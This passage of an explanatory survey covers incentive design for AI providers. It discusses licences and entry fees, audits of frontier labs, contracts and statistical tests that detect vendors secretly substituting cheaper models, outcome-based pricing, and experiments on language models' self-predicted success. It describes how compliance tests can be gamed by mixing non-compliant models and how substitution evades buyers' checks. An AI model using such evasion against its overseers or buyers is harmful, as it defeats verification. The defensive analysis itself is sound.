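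| The system almost never causes a certain harm | The rule of three | A limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate for typical inputs, but no limit for inputs that attackers choose |

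## Licences that make non-compliant AI providers stay out

A law may require an AI system to be accurate, to treat two groups alike and to avoid certain harms. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which of these requirements a regulator can enforce just by setting what providers may earn. They assume the regulator sees only a model's answers to a limited number of test cases and cannot inspect its internal workings. The provider built and trained the model, so it has a much better idea of whether the model complies.

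### Entry fees and licences

The provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. For each possible test result, the licence sets the most that the provider may earn, up to a fixed cap. What a provider can expect from a licence therefore depends on its evidence distribution, meaning the probabilities of the test results that its system would produce. Singh and colleagues want the menu to meet two conditions:

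- **Obedience:** no licence gives a non-compliant provider expected earnings above the fee.
- **Feasibility:** every compliant provider can find a licence with expected earnings above the fee.

If both conditions hold, compliant providers enter and the rest stay out, without the regulator having to judge any of them. Suppose the rule requires systems to be right in more than 70% of cases. The fee is 7 million, and the only licence lets a provider earn 10 million if its system gets one randomly drawn case right and nothing if it gets it wrong. A real test would use many cases, but one keeps the arithmetic simple. A provider with 70% accuracy expects to earn 7 million, which only covers the fee, while one with 75% accuracy expects to earn 7.5 million, a profit of 0.5 million. As in the contracts for drug trials, the earnings divided by the fee are an e-value.

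The regulator can let providers propose their own licences, as with Bates and colleagues' contracts. If a menu of licences already keeps non-compliant providers out, it will still do so after the regulator adds a licence that no non-compliant provider could expect to profit from.

### When a working menu exists

The paper's main result, Theorem 3.5, says that a menu can meet both conditions exactly when the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. Convex again means that the set contains every average of its members, and closed means that it contains its own boundary. One direction of the proof is short:

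1. Suppose two providers each expect at most the fee from every licence on the menu.
2. A third provider tosses a coin to choose between their two systems. Its expected earnings from any licence are the average of theirs, which is also at most the fee. A menu that deters the first two providers therefore deters the third.
3. Now take a series of deterred providers whose evidence distributions get closer and closer to some limit. Their expected earnings approach those of a provider at the limit, so that provider also expects at most the fee.
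4. The set of deterred providers is therefore convex and closed, whatever the menu. If the menu works, the deterred providers are exactly the non-compliant ones, so the non-compliant set must be convex and closed too.

To prove the other direction, Singh and colleagues use a standard theorem of geometry. If the non-compliant set is closed and convex, then for each compliant provider, some way of scoring test results gives that provider a higher average than any non-compliant one. The regulator turns the scores into earnings, scaled so that the best non-compliant provider expects to earn exactly the fee. The theorem doesn't determine the size of the compliant provider's profit, which may be tiny for a system that barely meets the rule.

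Closedness mostly affects how a rule is worded. A regulator can enforce "more than 70%" but not "at least 70%", because a provider at exactly 70% would have to profit when providers just below 70% did not. Convexity is a much more serious restriction.

### Two bad models and a coin

Suppose a medical system must be right more than 70% of the time in each of two groups of patients. Model A is right for 95% of the first group and 60% of the second, and model B is the reverse, so both break the rule. A provider that owns both can toss a coin for each patient to decide which model answers. The combined system is then right for (95% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 77.5% of each group, so it passes.

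The table shows expected earnings, in millions, when the fee is 7 million and the provider is tested on one patient, who is equally likely to come from either group. The first licence lets the provider earn 10 million for any correct answer. The second lets it earn 16 million for a correct answer in the first group and 4 million for one in the second.

| Provider | Accuracy in the two groups | First licence | Second licence |
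|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% and 60% | 7.75 | 8.8 |
| Model B | 60% and 95% | 7.75 | 6.7 |
| Coin toss between them | 77.5% and 77.5% | 7.75 | 7.75 |

The coin-tosser's expected profit from a licence is always the average of the expected profits with A and with B, so a licence that is profitable for the coin-tosser is also profitable with at least one of the two bad models. If the regulator makes every licence unprofitable with both models, it also shuts out the coin-tosser. This excludes an honest provider with a single model that is right for 77.5% of each group, because that provider would produce the same test results as the coin-tosser.

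A longer test can help a regulator tell model A from the coin-tosser. With 1,000 patients from each group, A would score about 60% in its weaker group and the coin-tosser about 77.5% in both, a difference the regulator could easily detect. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it treats the whole test result as a single draw and applies however a provider's answers depend on one another. A provider that tossed the coin only once, before the test, would still expect the average of A's and B's earnings.

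Even with a long test, the regulator would license a service made from two models that each break the rule. Singh and colleagues consider this a way around regulation, since the provider has not improved either model. Their objection seems too harsh if the rule is meant to guarantee each group a certain accuracy, because the coin toss does that. It is more convincing for a rule against bias. A lender could approve both groups at the same rate by tossing a coin between a model that favours one group and a model that favours the other, but every applicant would still face a biased model.

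### Why checklists cause trouble

Either half of the medical rule would be enforceable alone. If two systems are each right for at most 70% of the first group, so is any mixture of them. Combining the requirements causes the problem, because a provider breaks the combined rule by failing either one. The non-compliant set is then the union of two convex sets, one for each requirement, and such a union usually isn't convex. Longer checklists tend to have the same flaw, as do rules about accuracy in the worst-served group. A rule that let providers choose which of two requirements to meet would avoid it, because non-compliant providers would fail both, and so would any mixture of their systems.

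A regulator that wants to keep the checklist can treat every mixture of non-compliant systems as non-compliant too. This enlarged set is called the convex hull of the non-compliant systems. The stricter standard keeps out every non-compliant provider, but also some compliant ones. In the medical example, a system that is right for 100% of one group and 70% of the other just fails. Tossing a coin to choose between this system and one with the two accuracies swapped gives 85% accuracy in each group, so the regulator has to exclude that mixture as well. To enter, a provider now needs an average accuracy above 85% across the two groups. An honest provider with 80% in both groups complies with the original rule but stays out. On a graph of the two accuracies, the systems that comply with the original rule fill a square from 70% to 100% on each side, and the stricter standard cuts off half of it.

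Singh and colleagues also suggest replacing the requirement with a similar, enforceable one, such as a minimum weighted average of the groups' accuracies. Requiring an average above 70% would admit the honest provider, but also model A, which is wrong for 40% of the second group. The regulator therefore has to decide whether it is worse to exclude some good providers or to admit some bad ones.

### Experiments on backgrounds and fairness

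In a simulation of the coin-toss problem, Singh and colleagues prohibit three distributions of evidence over three possible results. Each distribution gives two of the results a probability of 35% and the remaining one 30%. A provider that picks among these distributions at random produces each result a third of the time. This provider can get a profitable licence if the regulator compares the evidence only with each prohibited distribution separately, but not if the regulator also tests against mixtures of them.

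Another experiment uses Waterbirds, a collection of images made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well using only the background. The non-compliant provider trains a standard image model to minimise average error, which encourages this shortcut. The compliant provider trains the same kind of model to minimise error on the combination of bird and background where error is highest.

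The regulator defines the non-compliant set as the first model and all its mixtures with random guessing, which makes the set convex. The fee is 15 and the cap is 250. As test images come in, a licence grows in value if the provider's declared model fits the results better than the closest non-compliant distribution does. The regulator uses the first 300 images to find that distribution. After that, the compliant provider's licence rises to the cap, while the other provider never recovers its fee. The difference comes from hard images, such as waterbirds on land, since the two providers earn about the same on easy ones.

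This result is less impressive than it looks because the regulator defined non-compliance using the same model it then caught. A model that relied on backgrounds in a different way might not fit that definition. A real regulator would need examples of every shortcut it wanted to prohibit, or a requirement it could measure directly.

The fairness experiment takes the second approach. Its rule requires the rates at which two groups receive a favourable decision, such as a loan, to differ by less than 60 percentage points. This limit is very lax, but it is adequate for a simulation. One group's rate is always 10%, and the other's is higher by the provider's true gap. The regulator looks at pairs of people, one from each group. The licence starts at the value of the fee and is multiplied after each pair by 1 + λ(0.6 − *d*), where *d* is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. The provider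 chooses λ, which sets the size of its bet. With λ at 0.5, the licence grows by 30% when the decisions match and shrinks by 20% when they differ. If the two decisions in a pair are independent, the licence's average growth is as follows:

| True gap | Pairs with different decisions | Average change in the licence per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 50% | +5% |
| 45 points | 54% | +3% |
| 50 points | 58% | +1% |
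| 60 points | 66% | −3% |

Over 30 runs, Singh and colleagues find that compliant providers take part once their gap is down to 45 points, but those with a gap of 50 may stay out. Decisions sometimes differ by chance, so the share of pairs with different decisions overstates the gap. A provider with a gap between 52.5 and 60 points complies with the rule but could never expect to profit, however many pairs the regulator collected. The advantage of this measure is that it is convex, unlike the original rule, because two models with opposite biases can cancel out under that rule.

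In another simulation, the regulator uses an ordinary statistical test to check whether a simple model uses a forbidden attribute, and the fee is 15% of what an approved provider can earn. As in the drug-trial examples, all rule-breakers enter if the test wrongly approves more than 15% of them, and compliant providers stay out if the test is so strict that fewer than 15% of them pass.

### What rational providers in a simulation can show

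The simulated providers enter whenever they expect to earn more than the fee, because the researchers defined them that way. The experiments can therefore show whether a licence rewards the intended systems, how much evidence this takes and which compliant providers lose out, but not whether a real company would stay out of a market because it expected to earn less than the fee. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real providers may dislike risk, reason imperfectly or coordinate with one another. As with the earlier contracts, an overconfident company with a bad system would still pay the fee.

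Singh and colleagues add that entry fees could favour large companies, and that a badly chosen measure could make a weak standard look rigorous. Their model also has only one provider, although many AI products combine one company's general model with another's adaptations. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this chain and finds that a weak safety standard for only the second company can make the final product less safe. The first company can cut its spending on safety, knowing that the second must meet the standard anyway.

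### How outsiders check safety claims now

Under Singh and colleagues' scheme, a provider's earnings depend on its test results. Existing checks on AI companies mostly lack this link.

Many developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit their models' risks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that existing regulations generally require a company to have some kind of safety policy but contain few substantive standards. A bad test result then has only the consequences the company wrote into its own policy.

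Under an accord with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January 2027. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord also doesn't reward companies for good audits or penalise them for bad ones.

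A new Illinois law requires independent third parties to audit the safety practices of frontier developers every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), gives 2028 as the starting year. These accounts describe a duty to undergo an audit, not a result that a company must achieve before it can sell its models.

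Outside reviews can still reveal a lot. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and that the private version also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

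Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

No licence or payment depended on METR's verdict, although Anthropic's reputation did. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether the redactions mattered to its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic could even veto publication of an October review of another section of the risk report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes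 (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

### Audits and what companies get for passing them

Brundage and colleagues argue for much deeper audits, in which independent experts with secure access to confidential information verify a company's safety claims. They say a company's own staff may share its blind spots and face pressure to approve a release on time. They also cite tests by government institutes in the UK and the US that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release.

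Brundage and colleagues' economic argument is about adverse selection. Careful developers spend more on safety, but careless ones can make similar claims. If buyers, insurers and government agencies could rely on audits, careful developers would win business that they now lose to cheaper rivals. A company's revenue would then depend partly on the audit's findings, as it does on test results under a licence. They recommend that governments start by requiring audits for the AI systems they buy, especially in health and defence.

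Such a licence works only if a careless company is unlikely to pass the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies may shop around for a favourable auditor, and that audits could turn into box-ticking. They are particularly worried about proposals to shield developers from liability in return for being audited. They think a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

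To meet the obedience condition, such an audit would have to be demanding. Suppose the shield is worth 500 million dollars to a developer and the audit costs 5 million. To deter a developer that knows its system is unsafe, the audit must give it at most a 1% chance of passing. If a shallow audit gave it a 50% chance, it would expect to gain 245 million by applying, so its willingness to be audited would not be evidence that its system was safe.

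## Payment by results for AI services

A licence or an audit covers the system that the vendor submitted for testing. The vendor then runs the service on its own computers, where it can send some of the buyer's requests to a cheaper model and still charge for the better one. This is moral hazard, and a contract that reveals the vendor's competence at the time of signing doesn't prevent it.

### Hidden model substitution

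The clearest evidence of model switching comes from unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models in countries where the developers don't offer it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 models offered by three such resellers. Eleven failed a test that identifies a model by its style of response, and three more differed substantially from the official version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The test is probabilistic, so a failure suggests substitution without proving it. The study used the official services only as a baseline, so it doesn't show whether they also switch models.

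A vendor can also lower quality without changing the model. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) cites a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes: the model began to decide how long to think, and the default effort level became medium. These changes save the vendor money, but they also give users faster answers, so they don't show that the vendor intended to cut quality.

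Buyers can sometimes detect from the text alone that a vendor has switched models. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses the buyer's own copy of the advertised model to calculate how improbable each response would be from that model. Honest differences in settings shift all the scores together, while a substitute model adds a few extreme outliers. In tests where the vendor sent 10% of requests to another model, the method had a median detection rate of 99% across 16 combinations of models and settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But in one combination, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, it never detected the switch.

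*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its audit can distinguish a substitute model from a small change in settings. The audit estimated that a substitute had written 53% of responses when it had written all of them, and 4% when the vendor had only adjusted the model's randomness.

*API-TAIL*'s method needs a copy of the advertised model, which buyers of closed models such as Claude or GPT can't get. They can still judge the work they receive and make payment depend on its quality.

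### Paying for each success

The most obvious contract pays a fee for each successful task. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show that this contract can fail when clients are free to leave at any time. Their figures come from *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard on which AI systems try to fix 50 real software bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 fixed 61% of the bugs at a cost of $27.03 per task, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 50% at $8.05.

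Suppose first that the client always sends 100 tasks. The strong model costs the vendor $18.98 more per task and raises the chance of earning the fee by 11 percentage points. The vendor will therefore use it if the fee is above 18.98 ÷ 0.11, or about $173.

Suppose the client has one problem to solve and leaves after the first success. The vendor earns one fee whichever model it uses, so its profit depends only on the cost of reaching that success. This cost averages 27.03 ÷ 0.61 = $44.3 with the strong model and 8.05 ÷ 0.50 = $16.1 with the weak one. The vendor gains $28.2 by using the weak model, and a higher fee would not change this. The same problem arises whenever the ratio of the strong model's cost per attempt to the weak model's (here 3.36) exceeds the ratio of their success rates (here 1.22).

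Other pairs of models give very different results. The last row below uses September 2026 figures from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which covers all 500 tasks.

| Strong and weak model | Success rates | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61% and 50% | $27.03 and $8.05 | $44.3 and $16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 High and Claude 3.7 Sonnet High | 72% and 54% | $9.28 and $7.78 | $12.9 and $14.4 |
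| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.2% and 93.0% | $1.15 and $0.04 | $1.20 and $0.04 |

With the second pair, the strong model is cheaper per success, so the vendor has no reason to switch. With the newest pair, the weak model is nearly as good and costs about a thirtieth as much, and many buyers would happily take it at a lower price. The difference matters more on harder work. On 42 tasks rated at one to four hours, Sol succeeded on 98% and Luna on 86%.

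These success rates are only estimates. The 61% for Opus 4.1 is the average of two runs on the same 50 tasks, which gave 54% and 68%.

### Paying only for an unbroken run

A client that knows how long it will stay can expect to pay less by offering a prize for a perfect record than by paying a fee per success. Over five tasks, the strong model has an 8.4% chance of succeeding on all of them and the weak one 3.1%, a higher ratio in the strong model's favour than for any other result. A prize of about $1,780 makes the strong model worthwhile, and the client expects to pay only about $151, compared with about $526 under a fee of $173 per success.

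This contract does not work if the client leaves after the first failure, because the record then always contains a failure and the vendor never earns the prize. Before the client leaves, the vendor expects to spend 27.03 ÷ 0.39 = $69.3 with the strong model and 8.05 ÷ 0.50 = $16.1 with the weak one. A vendor that foresees this uses the weak model or declines the contract.

Limiting the contract's length doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Velasevic and colleagues, the contract lasts at most two tasks. The strong model succeeds 75% of the time and costs the vendor 1 per task, while the weak one succeeds 25% of the time and costs nothing. The client pays 2 for one success out of one and 4 for two out of two. These payments would be enough if the client always stayed for a fixed number of tasks. But if the client leaves after a success on the first task and otherwise stays for the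 second, the vendor's expected profit is 0.25 with the strong model and 0.5 with the weak one.

### A contract that works whenever the client leaves

Velasevic and colleagues look for the contract with the smallest maximum payment that makes the strong model worthwhile under every exit rule the client might follow. Their main result is that the client should pay a fixed sum if, when the client leaves, the record is at least as probable with the strong model as with the weak one, and nothing otherwise.

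Each success makes the record 0.61 ÷ 0.50 = 1.22 times as probable with Opus 4.1 as with 3.7 Sonnet, and each failure makes it 0.39 ÷ 0.50 = 0.78 times as probable. Multiplying these factors gives a likelihood ratio. The client pays if the ratio is at least 1, which requires success on at least about 55.5% of the tasks.

The fixed sum has to be large enough for every exit rule. The table shows roughly what four such rules require if the contract lasts at most 25 tasks:

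| Client leaves | Chance of payment, strong model | Chance of payment, weak model | Extra cost of the strong model | Smallest sum that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first success | 61% | 50% | $28 | $260 |
| After the first failure | 37% | 25% | $53 | $440 |
| After 25 tasks | 77% | 35% | $475 | $1,130 |
| As soon as the likelihood ratio is below 1, but after at least two tasks | 20% | 6% | $175 | $1,200 |

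The sum must therefore be at least about $1,200, and other exit rules may require more.

The proof shows why no other contract can achieve this with a smaller maximum payment. Paying after a record that is more probable with the weak model only rewards switching, so the client should pay nothing after such a record. Paying after any other record rewards using the strong model, so the client should pay the maximum. For any one exit rule, the smallest possible sum is therefore the extra cost of the strong model divided by the difference in the chance of payment, and the client needs the largest of these sums across all exit rules. There are too many exit rules to check one by one, but Velasevic and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the largest sum quickly by working backwards from the last task.

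The contract has some awkward features. A client that leaves after one successful task owes the full sum of $1,200 or more. A client that leaves as soon as the likelihood ratio falls below 1 has a 63% chance of getting the first one or two tasks for free, even if the vendor uses the strong model. The theorem guarantees that the strong model is more profitable than the weak one, but it doesn't guarantee that an honest vendor will cover its costs.

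To protect the vendor, the client can use a more lenient test and refuse payment only if the record is more than a chosen number of times as probable with the weak model as with the strong one. This requires a larger sum, and the test can't be too lenient. One failure is only 1.28 times as probable with the weak model. If the test allowed that failure, every client would have to pay after a single task, and the vendor would have no reason to use the strong model for a client that might leave then. One remedy, which the theory allows, is to judge the service in batches, such as a month's work, so that the first decision about payment rests on more evidence.

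### When the client doesn't know the models

For clients who don't know how often each model succeeds, Velasevic and colleagues base the test on a success rate that the vendor promises. The test uses the same kind of betting score that drug regulators could use to set rewards. The score starts at 1. If the vendor promises 61%, the score is multiplied after each task by 1 + λ(0.61 − *s*), where *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ at 0.46, a success multiplies the score by 0.82 and a failure by 1.28, which reproduces the likelihood-ratio test exactly.

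If the client refuses payment only when the score is above 20, a vendor that keeps its promise on every task has at most a 5% chance of going unpaid, no matter when the client leaves. The client can calculate the score from the results alone, but to set a payment that deters the vendor from switching models, it needs to know both models' success rates and costs. In calculations for contracts of up to 25 tasks, bets close to 0.46 required only a slightly larger payment than the best contract.

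Vendors usually have more than two models to choose from. Velasevic and colleagues designed a contract to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 High more profitable for the vendor than Claude 3.7 Sonnet High, and found that it also deterred the vendor from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard. This was a fairly easy case, since Sonnet 4.5 High already cost less per success than 3.7 Sonnet High. In their invented examples, a contract that deterred the vendor from using one weak model sometimes failed to deter it from using another that was both less accurate and more expensive. A client therefore has to check each model the vendor might use.

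The theory also assumes that the client has enough bargaining power to set the terms. A hospital group might have that power, but a single subscriber would not.

### Choosing the model and the effort

A vendor chooses which model to use and how long it works on a task. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a contract that gives the vendor a fixed share of the value of the work. In their analysis, accuracy rises with the number of tokens the vendor pays for, but levels off. As its share grows, the vendor first buys more tokens for the cheap model and then, at some threshold, switches to the better one.

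Suppose the cheap model's accuracy levels off at 60% and the better one's at 90%, and the vendor needs at least a 2% share of the work's value to run the cheap model and 10% to run the better one. Under the paper's formulas, the vendor switches to the better model only when its share reaches about 70%. At that share the work is 77% accurate, but the buyer keeps only 30% of its value, equivalent to 23 points of accuracy. At a share of 14%, the vendor uses the cheap model and the work is 52% accurate, but the buyer keeps the equivalent of 44 points, so the buyer is better off accepting the cheap model than paying enough to get the better one.

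Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to six pairs of open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simulated buyers and vendors that learned by trial and error settled close to the predicted contracts. These vendors were built to maximise profit, like the simulated providers in the licence experiments.

### When checking the work is expensive

These contracts assume that the client can see whether each task succeeded. For a legal summary or a medical record, checking the work may cost more than producing it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that let the client make a cheap, rough check first and then decide whether to pay for a better one.

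Checking can use up all the value of a service. In one of their examples, good work is worth 2 to the client and costs the vendor 1, while bad work is worthless and costs nothing. The client can't tell them apart without an inspection that costs 1. Paying for the inspection and covering the vendor's cost takes the full 2, so the client gains nothing from good work.

The first experiment by Saig and colleagues uses existing data on three OpenAI models' answers to 805 prompts. The rough check is free and tests whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. The better check costs $0.30 and tests whether the answer is preferable to one by GPT-4 Turbo. They assume that an answer that passes the better check is worth $2 to the client.

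| Model | Vendor's cost per answer | Short answers | Short answers that pass the better check | Vendor's average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.0003 | 21% | 22% | $0.045 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.0003 | 10% | 39% | $0.045 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0047 | 11% | 46% | $0.050 |

Under the best contract, the buyer pays $0.03 for every long answer without further checks, but inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for those that pass. GPT-4o then earns the vendor about half a cent more than the other models (last column), just enough to cover its higher cost. Paying by length alone could not achieve this, because a bonus for long answers would favour GPT-4o mini and a bonus for short ones would favour GPT-3.5.

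The client's expected gain is $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt to the first check. When Saig and colleagues repeated the calculation on 100 random resamples of the prompts, the adaptive contract did better in 90% of them, usually by 1.5% to 21%. The models are several generations old, and the vendor's costs are estimated from public prices. The researchers also calculated which model would be most profitable rather than observing a vendor choose one.

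The second experiment uses results for six OpenAI models on 500 software bugs. GPT-5 fixed 65% of them, and GPT-5 mini fixed 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost. The client first runs two tests and can then run eight more. If tests are cheap, it should run the extra ones when the vendor passes both initial tests. If they are more expensive, it should run them only when the vendor fails both, and if they are very expensive, it should never run them. When the number of tests could also vary, the best design had three initial tests and 17 further ones.

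Saig and colleagues prove that the best contract is easy to compute if the vendor has only a few models, or if the two checks are independent and the client wants the most expensive model. In general, even finding a roughly optimal contract is computationally intractable.

Random inspections can reduce the cost further. In theory, the client could bring the cost of inspection close to zero by almost never inspecting and promising an enormous payment for passing, but few clients could afford that payment and few vendors would accept the gamble. A more practical rule is that inspection can only lower the payment. In one example with this rule, inspecting 62.5% of the time after a favourable first check reduced the client's total cost from 6.6 to 6.375.

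Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen use the question-answering experiment as a case study in their argument for changing how AI companies charge. They argue that a flat subscription rewards answers that cost little to produce, much as payment per token rewards long ones. They expect payment by results to spread if customers demand it, but if a few large companies come to dominate the market, only customers with enough bargaining power may get it. They also cite Amazon's 2026 guidance for businesses, which suggests paying an AI recruitment service one set amount for each candidate it screens successfully and another for each hire.

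### Paying for resolved cases

Customer service is where payment by results has gone furthest. Futurum's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* describes Salesforce as by far the largest vendor to adopt it, after smaller ones such as Decagon, Intercom and Zendesk. CX Foundation (2026) compares how four services decide that they have resolved a case:

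| Service | The case counts as resolved if | Price per case |
|---|---|---|
| Zendesk | The customer doesn't get in touch again within 72 hours | $1.50 |
| Salesforce | The customer says so | $2.00 |
| Crescendo | The case is closed and the customer became more satisfied during the conversation | $1.50 |
| Fin (made by Intercom) | The customer confirms it, or leaves without asking for a human within 24 hours | $0.99 |

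Only Salesforce's rule always requires the customer's agreement. Under Zendesk's and Fin's rules, a customer who gives up in frustration can count as a success, so a vendor could earn more by making it hard to reach a human. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* observes that naming resolution as the outcome is much easier than finding evidence of it that both sides accept.

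In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom executive says, "We now carry a lot of the risk". A fee for each resolved case gives the vendor a reason to use a good model. Suppose a strong model resolves 70% of cases and a weak one 40%. At $0.99 per resolved case, the strong model brings in about 30 cents more per conversation, so the vendor will use it if the extra cost is less than that. The problem of clients who leave after the first success is less serious here, because the client's customers keep arriving whatever happens in one conversation.

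The fee doesn't screen out weak vendors. If a conversation costs 10 cents to run, a vendor that resolves only 40% of cases still makes an average profit of about 30 cents per conversation, so it would gladly sign the contract.

### Refunds and guarantees

Some vendors promise a refund or compensation if the service disappoints. Under Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), a new customer who uses Fin for at least 250 paid conversations can ask for a refund within 90 days without giving a reason. The refund covers only what the customer spent on Fin, up to $1 million. Few customers would come near that limit, since at $0.99 per resolved case it would take about a million resolutions in 90 days. A customer with 250 resolutions would get back about $250.

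A weak vendor could afford this offer. In the earlier example, it collects about 40 cents per conversation and spends 10, so it still makes a profit unless it refunds about three quarters of its revenue. Open's *we'll refund every dollar, up to $2M, if our AI agent disappoints* suggests how easily a small company can match a large one. Open, a start-up, doubles Intercom's limit and gives customers 120 days, provided they have at least 500 paid conversations. The size of the limit is weak evidence of quality, though Open's system may still be good. A start-up might also be unable to pay if many large customers claimed at once.

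In a second offer with more at stake, Fin promises to pay $1 million to a customer in its "Success Program" if the resolution rate is below 65%. Suppose a strong vendor has a 5% chance of missing this target and a weak one has a 60% chance. The promise would cost the strong vendor $50,000 on average and the weak one $600,000. If the contract would otherwise earn either vendor a $300,000 profit, only the strong one would make the offer, so long as the weak one expected to have to pay. However, the programme is for high-volume customers, who have to apply. A vendor that can choose among applicants may accept those with easy questions, and a generous definition of resolution would make the target easier to reach.

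Exclusions can have a similar effect. Fini's 90% target applies only to "eligible queries", which exclude fraud reviews, legal escalations and some regulatory disputes. The customer must send at least 100,000 interactions in 90 days, and the guarantee covers only the customer's subscription fees for that period. The large sample makes the measured rate precise, but the rate covers only the easier part of the work.

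Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, guarantees productivity. According to its *AI should earn its keep*, the company converts engineering hours into money at a standard rate and compares the total with what the customer consumed over most of a year. If the value falls short, Cognition issues credits of up to $10 million. The result depends heavily on how the two sides count the hours. Credits also cost a vendor less than cash if customers can spend them only on its own service, and they are worth little to a customer who wants to leave. So a weak vendor might be able to make the same offer.

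### Insurance

Insurance could make a small vendor's guarantee more credible, because the insurer would pay even if the vendor had no money. But it could also make the guarantee less informative. Suppose an insurer covering the earlier promise of $1 million can't tell strong vendors from weak ones and expects equal numbers of each. To break even, it must charge $325,000. If contracts are worth $400,000 to each vendor, both kinds will buy the insurance and make the promise. Without insurance, a weak vendor making the promise would expect to lose $200,000.

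An insurer that tested each system could instead charge the strong vendor about $50,000 and the weak one about $600,000, and the weak vendor would stay out. A buyer would then learn more from the premium than from the guarantee, if the vendor disclosed the premium. Insurance also weakens the vendor's reason to keep using a good model after signing, unless the vendor bears part of each loss or the premium rises after claims.

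No published study appears to measure whether vendors that offer guarantees have better systems than those that don't. A useful study would compare refund rates and compensation payments with each system's results in independent tests on the same kinds of cases, but vendors with high refund rates have little reason to supply the data.

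## Experiments that offer contracts to language models

A vendor can test its system for months before offering a guarantee, but an AI agent that accepts jobs on its own has to judge from each job's description whether it will succeed. Its acceptance is evidence of competence only if that judgement is roughly right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) studies this judgement in three experiments, including one that offered models contracts with a reward and a penalty.

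### Predicting success before starting

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, to test models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. For each task, a model estimated the probability that it would solve it in one attempt, and separately wrote a solution. Barkan and colleagues warned the models that failing a task they had predicted they could solve would be a very serious mistake. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning, because a model that could reason privately might solve the task before giving its estimate.

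Every model overestimated its success rate. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the other two families showed no such trend.

An overconfident model's estimates can still be useful. If a model gives 90% to every task it can solve and 80% to every task it can't, a buyer can sort the tasks perfectly by estimate. The usual measure of this ability is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen task the model solved received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen task it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Most of the models scored above 0.5. Only in the Claude family did more capable models appear to score higher, and most Claude models still scored below several Llama and GPT models.

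### Nine contracts in a row

In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor whose goal was to maximise profit. A contract paid $1 for a correct solution and charged $1 for an incorrect one. The model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told the result. Each model received nine offers in a row and could see everything that had happened so far, so it had a chance to learn from its failures.

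Barkan and colleagues built the sequences from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each sequence had nine tasks, and each model faced all 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Whatever had come before, the next task had a 50% chance of being solvable, so a model that accepted every contract or declined every one would earn nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would accept half the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

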